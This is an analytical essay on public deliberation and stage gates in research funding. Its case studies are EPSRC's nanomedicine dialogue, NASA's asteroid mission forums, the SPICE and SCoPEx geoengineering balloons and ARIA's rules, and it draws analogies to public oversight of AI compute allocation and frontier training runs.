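The dialogue's effect on the science itself is harder to establish than its effect on the choice of topics. Jack Stilgoe, then at Demos and later one of the people who developed the idea of responsible innovation, told Corbyn that the test would be how different the research projects looked. EPSRC promised to inform applicants and reviewers about participants' hopes and fears. But it published the full report in August, after the August 5 deadline for outline proposals, so anyone relying on the published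 version would have read it too late for that first stage. The projects that Nanowerk (2009) describes include scanners intended as a cheaper alternative to MRI and a hand-held sensor from Newcastle University for infections such as MRSA. Both fit the public's preference for diagnosis, but researchers might well have proposed them without any dialogue.

The second stage differed from the plan. In February 2012, EPSRC and a government innovation agency awarded just over £6.5 million to seven projects in therapeutics and diagnostics, according to Nanowerk's *Investment in nanotechnology innovation to benefit healthcare sector* (2012). Companies led all seven, and only two had university partners that EPSRC had funded in the first stage. The two priorities had lasted almost four years. The participants' concern about who benefits is harder to see in these awards, although company leadership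 does not by itself mean that patients gained less.

### How much credit the dialogue deserves

The Strategic Advisory Team made the final recommendation and chose diagnosis and drug delivery, the two areas the public had ranked highest. A random choice of two of the six areas would have matched the public's top two one time in 15. But the team might have chosen the same areas without the public's ranking. Corbyn describes both as already attracting excitement worldwide, and clinicians and industry had also given their views.

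Theranostics is better evidence of the dialogue's influence. Scientists were enthusiastic about it, the public was not, and the call left it out. Jones said that the consultation had given EPSRC "something to think about which was not obvious", which suggests the experts would not have raised the same objection by themselves. However, the accounts do not include the advisory team's ranking before it heard from the public, so an outsider cannot measure the change. The dialogue probably helped to keep theranostics out of the call, but the evidence that it got the other two areas included is much weaker.

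Most of the evidence also comes from people close to the exercise. Jones advised EPSRC and sat on the dialogue's steering committee. The council had reasons both to present the dialogue as useful and to assure scientists that the public had not vetoed their work. John Wand, who headed the council's nanotechnology programme, told Corbyn that EPSRC wanted public support for nanotechnology to avoid another dispute like the one over genetically modified crops. This motive was partly instrumental, in Fiorino's sense, but the council still left out an area that scientists wanted.

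Later reviews differ on how much effect such dialogues have. Doubleday and Teubner examined six commissioned by British research councils and found that each had some effect, in the healthcare case on both the call and the council's wider work. Doubleday had been involved in the healthcare dialogue himself, and the review drew heavily on the projects' own evaluations. Chilvers and Macnaghten (2011), in *The Future of Science Governance*, reviewed 17 public dialogues sponsored by a government programme and judged that their impact on the institutions concerned "remains unclear". D'Angelo, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *The use of public engagement for technological innovation*, found that few such exercises had been formally evaluated. Writers cite the healthcare dialogue partly because it is better documented than most, and it may not be typical.

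Jones told Corbyn in 2008 that he knew of no other public consultation, in Britain or elsewhere, that had tangibly determined research funding. A Danish consensus conference on gene technology in 1987 may be an earlier example. On the usual account, the Danish parliament afterwards excluded animal projects from the national biotechnology programme. The lay panel may not have caused this decision, because members of parliament may already have shared its doubts. Without evidence of how they decided, the Danish case carries less weight than the British one.

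### Why the public's answer could matter

EPSRC could act on the public's advice because it controlled the money and, when the healthcare dialogue began, had decided to spend it but not on what. A jury like NanoJury could recommend more work on renewable energy, but someone else would then have had to find a budget and persuade its holder. EPSRC followed the advice without cancelling contracts or dismissing staff, and the scientists who lost out had only hoped for a grant. A funder that consulted the public after awarding the grants would have found the advice much more expensive to follow.

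The council could use the answer because the four groups were comparing six areas. They had to say which they wanted more, and in doing so they explained what they valued. If they had been asked only whether they supported nanotechnology in medicine, they would have said yes, which would not have helped the council write its call. Because the groups ranked the areas, anyone could also check the result by comparing the ranking with the published call.

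Finally, particular officials needed the answer by a particular time. Doubleday and Teubner found that, once the quality was high enough, the method did not explain a dialogue's effect. They stress early planning around a specific decision, visible support from senior managers, and staff who attend and can interpret what they hear. Decision-makers had taken part in some way in every case where they saw an effect. However, all six of their main cases had some effect, so they could not check whether failed dialogues lacked these features. The earlier nanotechnology exercises offer a rough comparison. Several had expert witnesses and careful facilitation, much like the healthcare dialogue, but nobody had a funding call to write when they ended.

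EPSRC had not promised to follow the ranking, but it had said publicly what decision the dialogue would inform, and it explained the outcome afterwards. The council therefore remained responsible for the decision. This partly answers a constitutional objection recorded in Soft Machines, that in a representative democracy the science minister answers to Parliament for the research budget, not to a small group of citizens. Some academics also feared for their autonomy. Jones gave normative and substantive reasons for consulting the public anyway, but thought the claim that consultation improves decisions still needed testing.

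Jones described the dialogue as expensive and slow, and did not expect EPSRC to repeat it for every decision. Doubleday and Teubner give no budget for the healthcare dialogue, but two others from the same period, on stem cells and synthetic biology, cost £300,000 and £334,000. That is about 2% of a £15 million call, which seems modest, but the same sum seems excessive for a single small grant.

The arrangement that made the answer useful also restricted it, because experts had drawn up the list and all six entries were uses of nanotechnology in medicine. Participants could not move the money to better nursing or to a cheaper treatment that did not use nanotechnology. Doubleday and Teubner notice the same pattern across the councils' dialogues, which mostly asked people to react to research-intensive solutions to social problems. They think this helps explain why participants responded so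 similarly, supporting the research conditionally and wanting its benefits shared fairly. In the healthcare dialogue, some of the public's interest in prevention went beyond any particular device, and a call for nanotechnology proposals could do little to address it.

The dialogue therefore dealt only with which aims to pursue, one of the four questions an AI developer might put to the public. EPSRC had already decided whether to fund nanomedicine and how much to spend. A developer could copy the method by listing several uses for an uncommitted share of next year's research compute and allocating it only after a panel had compared them. The panel would have no say over the developer's other compute or over whether to train the next model.

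## NASA's choice between two asteroid missions, 2014

In November 2014, NASA asked the public which of two robotic missions it should develop to bring asteroid material into orbit around the Moon. The question was more technical than those in EPSRC's consultation on nanomedicine, where people could say what they wanted from medicine without knowing much about nanotechnology. The case is therefore a harder test of whether lay people can judge research options.

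### The two missions

NASA announced the Asteroid Redirect Mission in April 2013, in response to President Obama's goal of sending astronauts to an asteroid by 2025. A robotic spacecraft would move asteroid material to the Moon, and a crew would then fly out to study it. By 2014 NASA was considering two ways to do this. Option A would capture a small asteroid whole, while Option B would take a boulder from a much larger one. *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015), the organisers' report on the public forums, describes what each option would involve.

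| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An asteroid about 10 metres across | A boulder 1–3 metres across, on an asteroid of about 100 metres |
| Capture system | An inflatable bag | Robotic arms, on a craft that can land on an asteroid |
| Main uncertainty | The target's size and composition | Whether the boulder would come loose |
| Use in planetary defence | Could test an ion beam or a gravity tractor | Could test a stronger gravity tractor |
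| Other possible use | Removing debris from Earth's orbit | Collecting samples from the moons of Mars |

Planetary defence means protecting the Earth from asteroid impacts. A gravity tractor is a spacecraft that flies beside an asteroid and uses its own gravity to pull the asteroid slowly off course. The pull is stronger if the spacecraft is carrying a boulder.

The mission's primary goal was to develop solar electric propulsion, which moves heavy cargo with much less propellant. Both options would do this, and NASA's early cost estimates for each were below $1.25 billion. NASA could therefore choose either and still meet that goal, but it would have to build one capture system and drop the other.

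### The forums in Phoenix and Boston

NASA worked with the Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology network (ECAST), a group of universities, science museums and policy researchers. ECAST had planned its forums on asteroid threats for December 2014. Issues in Science and Technology's *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, a collection of accounts by organisers, NASA staff and participants, reports that NASA's leaders asked for an earlier date so they could consider the public's views before choosing a mission. The forums took place in Phoenix on November 8 and in Boston on November 15.

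ECAST advertised for participants in the press, on social media and on Craigslist, rather than drawing names by lot as the organisers of a citizens' assembly do. From the 466 people who applied, it chose two groups that roughly matched the populations of Arizona and Massachusetts, giving low priority to people who worked in space research, belonged to a space advocacy group or had attended a launch. Each participant received $100. People without a high-school education were still heavily under-represented. The most common reason for coming was to learn about NASA's future missions, so the groups were probably keener on space than their neighbours. Tomblin and colleagues report 98 participants in Phoenix and 88 in Boston in their summary, but 96 and 87 in their account of recruitment.

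Participants received background papers a few days in advance. On the day, they watched a planetarium show and then held four discussions: on detecting asteroids, deflecting them, the two mission options and later travel to Mars. They sat at tables of six to eight with a trained facilitator. They could send questions to NASA experts, whose answers appeared on a screen for the whole room.

The session on the two options lasted an hour. After a video, each table had 15 minutes to discuss the trade-offs and 10 minutes to write a joint recommendation. Members then filled in individual ballots and gave their reasons. ECAST surveyed participants' knowledge and attitudes before and after the forum, but members cast these ballots only after the discussion, so the ballots show what people preferred once informed but not how many had changed their minds.

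### What participants preferred

Option B won 76% of the 179 individual votes, with 91% in Boston and 62% in Phoenix. Of the 27 tables, 21 recommended Option B, four recommended Option A, and two, both in Phoenix, reached no agreement. Tomblin and colleagues trace the lack of agreement to a belief that exploration should be left to private industry.

All 31 people who mentioned going to Mars in their written reasons chose Option B, as did all 24 who mentioned the gravity tractor and 20 of the 21 who mentioned planetary defence. People who wrote about the asteroid sample tended to choose Option A, which was meant to return a bigger one, as did those who wanted to clear up space debris. Participants at tables that favoured Option B also liked having more control over which asteroid the spacecraft would visit.

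ECAST's wording of the question probably explains some of this pattern. The ballot asked which option was better "given NASA's Proving Ground strategy", a plan for missions near the Moon that would prepare for Mars. The background material linked Option B to Mars and described it as more useful for planetary defence, which participants had just spent three hours on. Anyone who accepted the question and trusted the material was already likely to choose Option B. One participant complained that "NASA wants us to select Option B", and another said a question about the strategy was leading. Tomblin and colleagues concluded that the strategy did not unduly influence the vote, though they accept that the morning's sessions may have made planetary defence seem more urgent. Most participants rated the information as unbiased.

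The gap between the cities is a reason not to rely much on the exact percentages. Both groups had the same background material. A probe had landed on a comet in the week before the Boston forum, and one table there compared the landing to Option B, but nobody has shown that this explains the gap.

### What NASA did with the result

ECAST gave NASA an interim report on December 1, 2014. ECAST had used notes from individual tables to reconstruct people's reasoning, and NASA's specialists found that reasoning more useful than the percentages. On December 17 NASA postponed its decision. The Space Review reports that Robert Lightfoot, the official leading the work, hinted that day that Option B looked better because NASA could reuse more of that option's technology.

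NASA chose Option B in March 2015. Lightfoot said that it carried less risk in selecting a target and would let NASA test more technologies (Davis, 2015, *Meet NASA's Winning Asteroid Redirect Spacecraft, and the Asteroid It May Visit*). Participants had given similar reasons, but this is weak evidence that they influenced the decision, because they had learned about those advantages from material that NASA helped prepare.

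NASA also made a trade-off that participants had not considered. The forum material treated the two options' costs as about equal, but by the time of the decision NASA expected Option B to cost $100 million more (Scientific American, *NASA Chooses a Boulder as the Next Destination for Its Astronauts*). That is about 8% of the mission's $1.25 billion cost excluding launch (Klotz 2015, *NASA picks an asteroid rock to pave the road to Mars*). We cannot tell from the votes whether participants thought the boulder was worth the extra money.

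NASA officials differ on how much the forums affected the decision. Jason Kessler, who ran the programme that commissioned the forums, told Issues in Science and Technology that the results were not among the final decision criteria, although leaders asked for a summary as additional information. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, would not call public support the deciding factor but thought it was maybe "what pushed it over the threshold". He had expected participants to choose Option B because he and his colleagues considered it the most logical choice. These accounts show that NASA's leaders looked at the public's views before deciding, but not that NASA would have chosen differently without them.

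The blogger Keith Cowing argued that NASA had paid for advice on a choice it had already made (Cowing, 2015). ECAST's final report came out five months after the choice, but managers had received the interim results nearly four months before it. Taming Complexity's blog post *Why NASA's Asteroid Redirect Mission Failed* makes a better criticism, that the forums were well run but tacked on to an existing process. Scientists disagreed about whether the mission was worth flying at all. Kessler's team limited the forums to how NASA should capture an asteroid, not why, partly because colleagues feared that public discussion would add to the bad feeling about the mission. Choosing Option B did not win over the sceptics, according to SpaceNews, and the whole asteroid programme ended in 2017.

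NASA has not repeated the exercise, though cost is unlikely to be the main reason. ECAST had offered a pilot for under $200,000, a tiny fraction of the mission's budget. Kessler thinks it matters more to have a champion inside the agency who will take the risk. Torres and Fowler's *Creatively interpreting policy to move science forward* describes how much persuasion the forums required. Staff won colleagues over in small meetings and presented the forums as an extension of existing policy.

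### Whether lay people can judge technical options

One objection to consulting the public is that people without training cannot tell a sound technical claim from a poor one. A retired teacher, for example, cannot check whether a robotic arm can pull a boulder off an asteroid. If her preference between the missions depends on that claim, it seems to add nothing to an engineer's opinion and may add mistakes.

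The usual reply is that a choice like NASA's combines two kinds of judgment. Engineers estimate what each option would cost, how likely it is to work and what it would bring back. Someone must then decide whether a bigger sample matters more than practice for Mars, how much danger to astronauts is acceptable and who should benefit. Engineering training does not make a person better at answering those questions. Tomblin and colleagues likewise distinguish technical uncertainties from those that depend on social values.

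Participants gave clear and mostly consistent answers about values. They ranked science, planetary defence and technology for human spaceflight far above the other four goals on their list, including the economic potential of asteroids, and put "performing an exciting mission" last. They accepted that exploration is dangerous, but not that NASA should compromise on safety to save time. On a scale from 1 (acceptable) to 5 (unacceptable), they gave 2.1 to injuries during the exploration of Mars, 2.9 to deaths, and 4.3 to launching a crew without fully qualified life support to reach Mars sooner.

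Participants' judgments also depended on the facts they were given. In the session on deflecting asteroids, many people refused to use nuclear explosives against a small asteroid but reluctantly accepted them against one that could devastate a continent or the planet, though a minority still refused. Engineers can estimate how well the explosives would work, but that will not settle a moral disagreement about using them.

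The evidence on technical understanding is more mixed. One Phoenix table asked the experts whether the material's value would change if the asteroid captured under Option A turned out to be a loose pile of rubble. The experts replied that astronauts could still visit it, though its scientific interest might vary. At another table a participant called rubble "useless", and nobody corrected this, although the answer had been on the screen. Some people also misread probabilities. One wrote that a lower chance of impact made their strategy "even more certain". Surveys show large gains in knowledge, but they were an easy test because participants rated their own awareness of facts that the survey stated.

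ECAST's observers sat at eight of the 27 tables. Tomblin and colleagues report, based on four of these, that the discussions were generally of high quality and that few errors went uncorrected. They also organised the forums, so an independent assessment would be more convincing.

Participants could not have discovered by themselves that the cost estimates would diverge or that the boulder might be larger than they were told. *Asteroid Redirect Robotic Mission*, by Mazanek, Merrill and colleagues, gives the NASA engineers' estimate of its size as typically 2–4 metres across. Even the specialists had only provisional figures. Lightfoot indicated that an independent cost assessment might come only after the choice, according to The Planetary Society's *NASA Delays Asteroid Redirect Mission Concept Selection until 2015* (2014).

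The two kinds of judgment are also harder to separate than the reply suggests. Whether a rubble pile counts as a failure depends on whether the mission is for science or for practising with astronauts, so an expert who lists rubble as a risk has already made part of that value judgment. Participants therefore need enough technical knowledge to notice such assumptions, even if they leave the calculations to engineers. *Epistemic Standards for Participatory Technology Assessment* (Durán and Pirtle, 2020) addresses how much is enough, and points out that organisers must decide how much information and time to provide. An hour was enough for participants at most tables to give reasons for a preference, but not to examine NASA's estimates.

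The forums are therefore good evidence that lay people can say something useful about a technical choice. They give much less support to letting lay people make the estimates, or to having them deliberate without experts who can correct mistakes.

### A similar choice about AI compute

Suppose an AI developer must divide next year's research compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Safety work would get 5% under one plan and 20% under the other. As at NASA, the total is fixed and the choice depends on both estimates and values. Specialists would estimate how long the second plan would delay new capabilities and how much it would reduce the chance of a serious accident. A panel could judge how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety, and whether it is fair for people who will never use the product to share the risk.

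The estimates would be harder to supply than NASA's, because AI specialists disagree about how large the dangers are and how much extra compute would improve safety. A panel would therefore need to hear the range of opinion rather than one agreed figure. The categories also overlap, since training a model to follow instructions reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. A company could raise its safety share just by relabelling such work. The experts at NASA's forums worked for the agency that had to choose, but an AI panel would need some experts who did not work for the developer.

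A company would probably share some of the necessary facts and withhold others.

| What a panel member would need to know | What a company might refuse to disclose |
|---|---|
| How much compute each kind of work gets now, and how staff classify mixed projects | The total, which could help rivals to estimate the size of the next model |
| What each kind of work achieved last year | Experiments that reveal how to build a better model |
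| What unreleased models can do, and how they have failed | Security weaknesses that an attacker could use |
| What the company would delay or drop under each plan | Product dates and agreements with customers |

The panel could hear some of this in confidence, but outsiders could not then check its reasoning. Another way is to ask members for conditional answers, such as the longest delay they would accept if it halved the chance of a serious accident. NASA would have learned more from its forums by asking how much extra participants would pay for Option B. An AI developer, though, would still supply the estimates that turn a conditional answer into a plan, and it could choose estimates that favour the plan it already wanted.

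## A geoengineering experiment halted at a stage gate, 2011 to 2012

A funder can divide a project into stages and withhold money for the next stage until the researchers meet set conditions. EPSRC did this in 2011 with a plan to pump water up a pipe to a tethered balloon. The test was almost harmless, but it drew fierce opposition because it was part of a project on cooling the planet. The researchers called it off in 2012, although nearly all the members of the public who had studied the plan were willing to let it proceed.

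### A balloon, a pipe and some water

One form of geoengineering would spread reflective particles in the stratosphere so that slightly less sunlight reached the ground. Volcanoes do this naturally. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth by 0.5°C for a few years, according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*. But the particles would not remove carbon dioxide, which would keep making the oceans more acidic. If the spraying stopped while carbon dioxide levels were still high, temperatures would rise quickly.

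The Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering project (SPICE) investigated this idea with money from EPSRC and Britain's environmental research council. Most of the work took place indoors. The University of Cambridge's *SPICE Project announced at British Science Festival* describes studies of past volcanic eruptions and computer models of the effects on ozone and rainfall. Engineers also studied how to deliver the particles, perhaps through a 20-kilometre pipe hanging from a giant helium balloon. They wanted to test a one-kilometre version outdoors to see how it moved in the wind. According to The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project*, the test would have pumped up 100 kilograms of water an hour, and the cost of SPICE as a whole was £1.6 million.

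Slides published by the US National Academies describe the test both as a balloon spraying water and as Britain's first field trial of climate-engineering technology. Opponents cared about the test's role as a first field trial. In an open letter to the minister responsible for climate policy, an international group of campaign organisations called SPICE a dangerous distraction from cutting emissions. They thought it would signal that Britain was "not negotiating in good faith" on climate change. In *Deliberating stratospheric aerosols for climate geoengineering and the SPICE project*, Pidgeon, Parkhill, Corner and Vaughan (2013) explain that disputes over technology often have little to do with the size of the physical risk. Some opponents feared that the trial would make further climate engineering more likely.

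Some supporters also saw the test as a step towards something larger. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre praised SPICE as a "vital first-step" in the research needed before anyone could consider large-scale geoengineering. Both sides therefore thought the research might lead to large-scale geoengineering, but they disagreed about whether to pursue it, and a safety assessment of the balloon could not settle that disagreement.

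### The gate and the public workshops

Manufacturers had long used stage gates to decide whether to invest more in a new product, usually on technical and commercial grounds. The research councils added social and ethical conditions to theirs. They funded the indoor work but withheld the money for the outdoor test until the SPICE team had satisfied an independent panel on five conditions. The panel consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and someone from a civil society organisation. It advised the councils, which made the decision.

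None of the five panel members was a lay person chosen by lot. The panel learned about public opinion from a report on workshops that the councils had commissioned for the purpose. Pidgeon, who had served on the 2004 nanotechnology inquiry, and his colleagues held the workshops in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, with 8 to 12 participants in each city and 32 in total. Recruiters approached people in public places, aiming for a mix of ages, incomes and education, and said only that the discussions would be about society's responses to climate change. Nobody could therefore have joined out of an interest in geoengineering, whereas participants in NASA's forums had applied to discuss asteroids.

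Each workshop lasted a day and a half. On the first day, participants discussed climate change and heard an expert describe four techniques, two for removing carbon dioxide and two for reflecting sunlight. As homework, they explained what they had learned to a friend or relative. On the second day, the researchers introduced the balloon test, and participants wrote their own questions and put them to an engineer from SPICE. The researchers avoided calling any technique natural or presenting geoengineering as an emergency measure. They also gave no cost estimates, because nobody could make reliable ones.

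By the end of the first day, most participants had a poor opinion of stratospheric particles. They thought the particles would treat a symptom of climate change and doubted that countries would ever agree on how to use them. But on the second day, almost all were willing to let the balloon test proceed as limited engineering research. Pidgeon and colleagues call this "reluctant acceptance" and warn against reading it as support for geoengineering. Participants wanted the test to be safe and the team to be open about it, especially with people living near the site. They also wanted funders to give ethics and governance as much weight as science, and governments to start work on international rules immediately.

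Their questions went well beyond safety. Several people asked how a one-kilometre pipe carrying water could show whether a 20-kilometre pipe would work. One objected to the order of the research, saying "you've got to see whether the technique works before you can deliver it". Making this criticism of the research priorities took no engineering training. The engineers had a partial answer. Other SPICE researchers were already modelling the effects, and pumping fluid up a long pipe is a hard problem in itself.

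Thirty-two people from one country cannot speak for the whole world, which geoengineering would affect. Recruitment also left out the most committed supporters and opponents. Pidgeon and colleagues accepted both limits and expected the SPICE team to consult interest groups separately.

### The panel's verdict

The panel met in June 2011. According to Stilgoe and colleagues, the team satisfied the panel on safety and regulation but had more work to do on everything else.

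| Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks | Met |
| The test complies with regulations | Met |
| The team can explain the project's nature and purpose clearly to outsiders, and has taken advice on this | The team should plan how to inform people near the site, in the light of the workshops |
| The team has described possible future uses and their effects, and will review them | The team should keep the risks, ethics and social questions under review in a "living document" |
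| There are ways to find out what the public and interest groups think about those uses | The workshops met the public part, but the team still had to consult interest groups |

The panel requested the living document partly because workshop participants kept asking what would come after the test. Pidgeon and colleagues consider such concerns more useful to the panel than the public's limited approval.

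The councils postponed the test, but the process had weaknesses. Phil Macnaghten and Richard Owen, who later developed the responsible innovation framework with Stilgoe, thought the conditions should have existed before anyone conceived the project, and that nobody should have announced a test date until the team had met them. An announced date makes a gate look like a formality and any later delay look like a defeat for the researchers.

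### Why the team cancelled

Matt Watson of Bristol University, who led SPICE, announced in May 2012 that the team had called off the test. Pidgeon and colleagues attribute the decision mainly to problems with a patent application for the pipe technology, which two people connected with the project had filed before SPICE began. Outsiders could therefore ask whether someone stood to profit from publicly funded research into geoengineering. Watson was also uneasy about the lack of agreed rules for such experiments.

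Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team, gave Physics World a different reason. He said EPSRC had still not let the project through the gate, and "we've decided we've had enough of waiting".

Public deliberation therefore deserves little credit or blame for the outcome, since the participants would have allowed the test with conditions. The stage gate had more effect, because the councils' delay kept the balloon on the ground long enough for the patent to become an issue. But none of the gate's five conditions covered ownership of the technology, so the panel had little reason to look for a patent. Some workshop participants had said, unprompted, that they distrusted commercial involvement in geoengineering. A sixth condition based on that concern might have exposed the problem a year earlier.

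The gate also applied only to SPICE. In September 2022, other researchers in Britain launched a weather balloon that released a few hundred grams of sulphur dioxide, a cooling agent, into the stratosphere, as Temple (2023) reported in *Researchers launched a solar geoengineering test flight in the UK last fall*. SPICE had halted a roughly similar test that would have released water.

### Harvard's balloon in Sweden

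A Harvard team tried to set up a stage gate without a public funder. David Keith and Frank Keutsch planned the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), which would have released particles in the stratosphere and measured how they behaved. University and philanthropic money paid for the work. According to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard set up an external advisory committee in 2019. The researchers promised not to fly without the committee's formal recommendation.

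They applied this promise even to an equipment test that would have released no particles, planned for June 2021 near Kiruna in northern Sweden. Keutsch's research group pointed out that more than 300 stratospheric balloon flights had taken place in 2019. It chose Sweden for practical reasons, including suitable winds and an experienced operator, after finding no American company that could launch in time.

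The Saami are an Indigenous people whose homeland includes northern Sweden. In February 2021 the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups demanded that Harvard's committee and the Swedish Space Corporation, which would have launched the balloon, cancel the flight. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* summarises their reasons. As with SPICE, they objected to what the flight would lead to, because they believed the technology could have catastrophic consequences. They also objected that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society.

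At the end of March the Swedish company and Harvard jointly decided not to fly that year, according to the Saami Council's *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard*. The committee recommended suspending flights in Sweden until it had heard from the public there, and The Harvard Crimson reported that the committee planned a "listening-based engagement activity". The team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work, and Keutsch gave up the experiment in March 2024 without the balloon ever having flown. Shaw and Stock's announcement gives no reason, so we can't say how much the Saami Council's opposition contributed to the final decision, though it clearly contributed to the delay in 2021.

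The Saami Council took part uninvited, as an organised group with a claim to the place. It had more influence on the flight than the British workshops had on SPICE, although its members had not deliberated as a mini-public does. The committee might have heard the objection sooner if the team had asked people in Sweden before choosing the site. Scientific American reports that the committee's final advice to future projects was to begin engagement as early as possible and not to guess a community's concerns. In *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (2024), committee members argue that standard rules, set in advance, can reduce such tensions.

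### ARIA's rules since 2025

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, now has rules of this kind. It is spending £56.8 million on research into climate cooling, which will include five small outdoor experiments according to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the British Parliament. ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* sets out what a team must do before it receives money for an outdoor experiment:

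- It must keep the experiment small and release nothing toxic, and any effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible.
- It must identify the people the experiment could affect and let them help to design it. If local support is insufficient, ARIA puts the experiment on hold.
- It must obtain an independent environmental and legal assessment and share the findings with the community.
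- It must submit its plans to an oversight committee, which judges their scientific value, their risks, the quality of the engagement and the wider effects on society.

According to its *Community engagement*, ARIA pays for the engagement and provides expert help. Under ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance* (2025), the committee can reject a first application on its own but can only advise on a revised one. ARIA's chief executive makes the final decision, answers to Parliament for it and must publicly explain any departure from the committee's advice. Committee members may criticise the decision in public. All the teams have signed a binding pledge to publish their data and let other researchers use their patents free of charge. Such a pledge would have solved part of SPICE's patent problem, although an inventor could still profit from commercial use. Stilgoe sits on the committee,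 which helps explain why the process resembles SPICE's gate.

One example of this process is the committee's advice on a proposed series of experiments to thicken Arctic sea ice in northern Canada. ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the funding nine days after receiving the advice, in a letter to the committee titled *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025). He was satisfied that the two communities nearest the work, Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq, had consented. But he required a legal assessment and more contact with national and international Inuit organisations to build their consent over time. ARIA therefore treated only the consent of the people closest to the site as essential, and the experiments could begin before those organisations had agreed.

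### A stage gate for a training run

A gate for frontier AI would first need a trigger, a measurable event that obliges the developer to stop and apply. The obvious trigger is the planned size of the run. A fixed number of operations would soon apply to routine work, because the compute in frontier runs grows about fivefold a year. A relative trigger would last longer, such as any run that would use more than five times the compute of the largest run that had already passed. At the present rate of growth, a developer at the frontier would reach that trigger about once a year, or about every five months if it were set at twice the compute. The rule would have to count pre-training and later reinforcement learning together, or a developer could stay below the limit by splitting one run into two.

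The developer should submit its application before its leaders approve the run and before anyone announces a release date. By then it will often have ordered the chips, but it can use them for other work while it waits. The gate would not cover the small experiments that account for most research spending.

SPICE's conditions translate fairly well, with ownership added:

- The developer has shown that it can protect the weights from theft and keep AI agents inside their test environment during training.
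- The run complies with the law and with the developer's own published safety policy.
- The developer has stated publicly what the new model is for and why the current one is not enough.
- It has described what is likely to follow if the run succeeds, including the next run, and will update this account as results come in.
- A mini-public has considered the purpose of the run, and the developer has answered its recommendations with reasons.
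- The developer has disclosed who stands to profit from the run, including investors who also sell it computing power.

Lay members of the mini-public could say what they want from a new model and what risks they would accept in return, ideally before the developer has designed the run. A standing panel would then check the evidence on each condition. It would need security and machine learning specialists who do not work for the company, as well as people from outside the field. ARIA pays its committee members £575 a day for about a day a month, or roughly £55,000 a year for eight people. An AI panel would have far more to read, but even at a hundred times that cost, it would be cheap compared with a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

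If the panel refused, the run would not start. The developer could correct the faults the panel named and apply again, as ARIA's applicants do, and the panel would publish its reasons, except for details that could help an attacker. Hunt's complaint about waiting is a reason to set a deadline, perhaps 60 days. The rules would then have to specify what happens if the panel misses it. At SPICE's gate, nothing could proceed without a decision, so a slow decision had the same effect as a refusal. If a missed deadline counted as permission, as developers would no doubt prefer, a developer could get permission by sending the panel more documents than it could read in time.

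OpenAI's pause in August 2026 resembled a stage gate, except that the company itself set the safety requirements and decided when it had met them.

Two differences from SPICE would make an independent gate harder to run for AI training. First, the public cannot see a training run. A balloon a kilometre up is visible for miles, and the Saami Council could object to SCoPEx because the team had published its plans. From the outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. The panel would have to rely on the developer to report that it had reached the trigger, unless it could inspect the company's computing records or hear from staff in confidence. Second, a training run has no obvious local community. Neighbours may object to a data centre's noise or power demand, but the model will affect people everywhere, so ARIA's solution of asking those closest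 to the site does not help much.

The other difference is that an AI developer usually pays for its own training runs. EPSRC could stop the balloon by withholding funding, which required no new legal power. Geoengineering is starting to lose this safeguard too. Stardust Solutions, a private company, has raised $60 million from investors, and Cynthia Scharf of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, told LatestLY that she worried about private money "that's not accountable to anyone". Another company, Make Sunsets, began releasing sulphur dioxide from balloons over Mexico in 2022, and the Mexican government responded with a ban.

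Harvard showed that an institution can set up a stage gate for its own research. But Harvard had no investors waiting for SCoPEx to make money, and it depended on an outside company to launch the balloon. AI developers also depend on outside companies, for chips and electricity, but these suppliers sign contracts long before a particular run and earn more when the developer trains more.

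## Public-input exercises run by AI companies, 2022 to 2026

Several AI companies have voluntarily consulted the public about their models since 2022. They mostly asked how a chatbot or an AI agent should behave, and the answers changed some written rules and one test model. None of their published questions were about which research a company should fund or whether it should start a training run.

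### Which risks to measure

The exercise closest to public deliberation on the aims of frontier AI research took place in June 2023, when the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, asked the public which harms from language models researchers should measure and reduce. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would meet some participants, consider the results and respond to them.

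The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a two-week online exercise with a thousand Americans, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants saw two possible answers at a time to the question of what matters most in making AI safe for the public, and picked the one they preferred. They could also add answers for others to judge. The exercise, which the organisers called an "alignment assembly", was closer to a poll that the participants helped to write. Only six of them went on to discuss the subject, at a meeting with OpenAI.

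The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements on the final list, but participants wrote all of the top five. The highest-ranked statement was that people should fully understand what these systems are and how they work, because relying on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". The second was that there should be sufficient regulation, and the lowest-ranked was that regulations should be removed and the technology allowed to "run wild".

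The organisers also sorted the statements into 15 categories and found that oversight, understanding and governance ranked above every specific type of risk. This finding is weaker than the ranking of individual statements, because the oversight and understanding categories had only five statements each. The exercise was meant to produce a list of risks to test for, but many participants cared more about who would be in charge of AI.

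One participant wrote that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". The organisers removed this statement because they had planned the exercise around tests for language models and could not turn it into one. The other participants therefore never voted on whether companies should develop AI, and nobody learned how many agreed with the statement.

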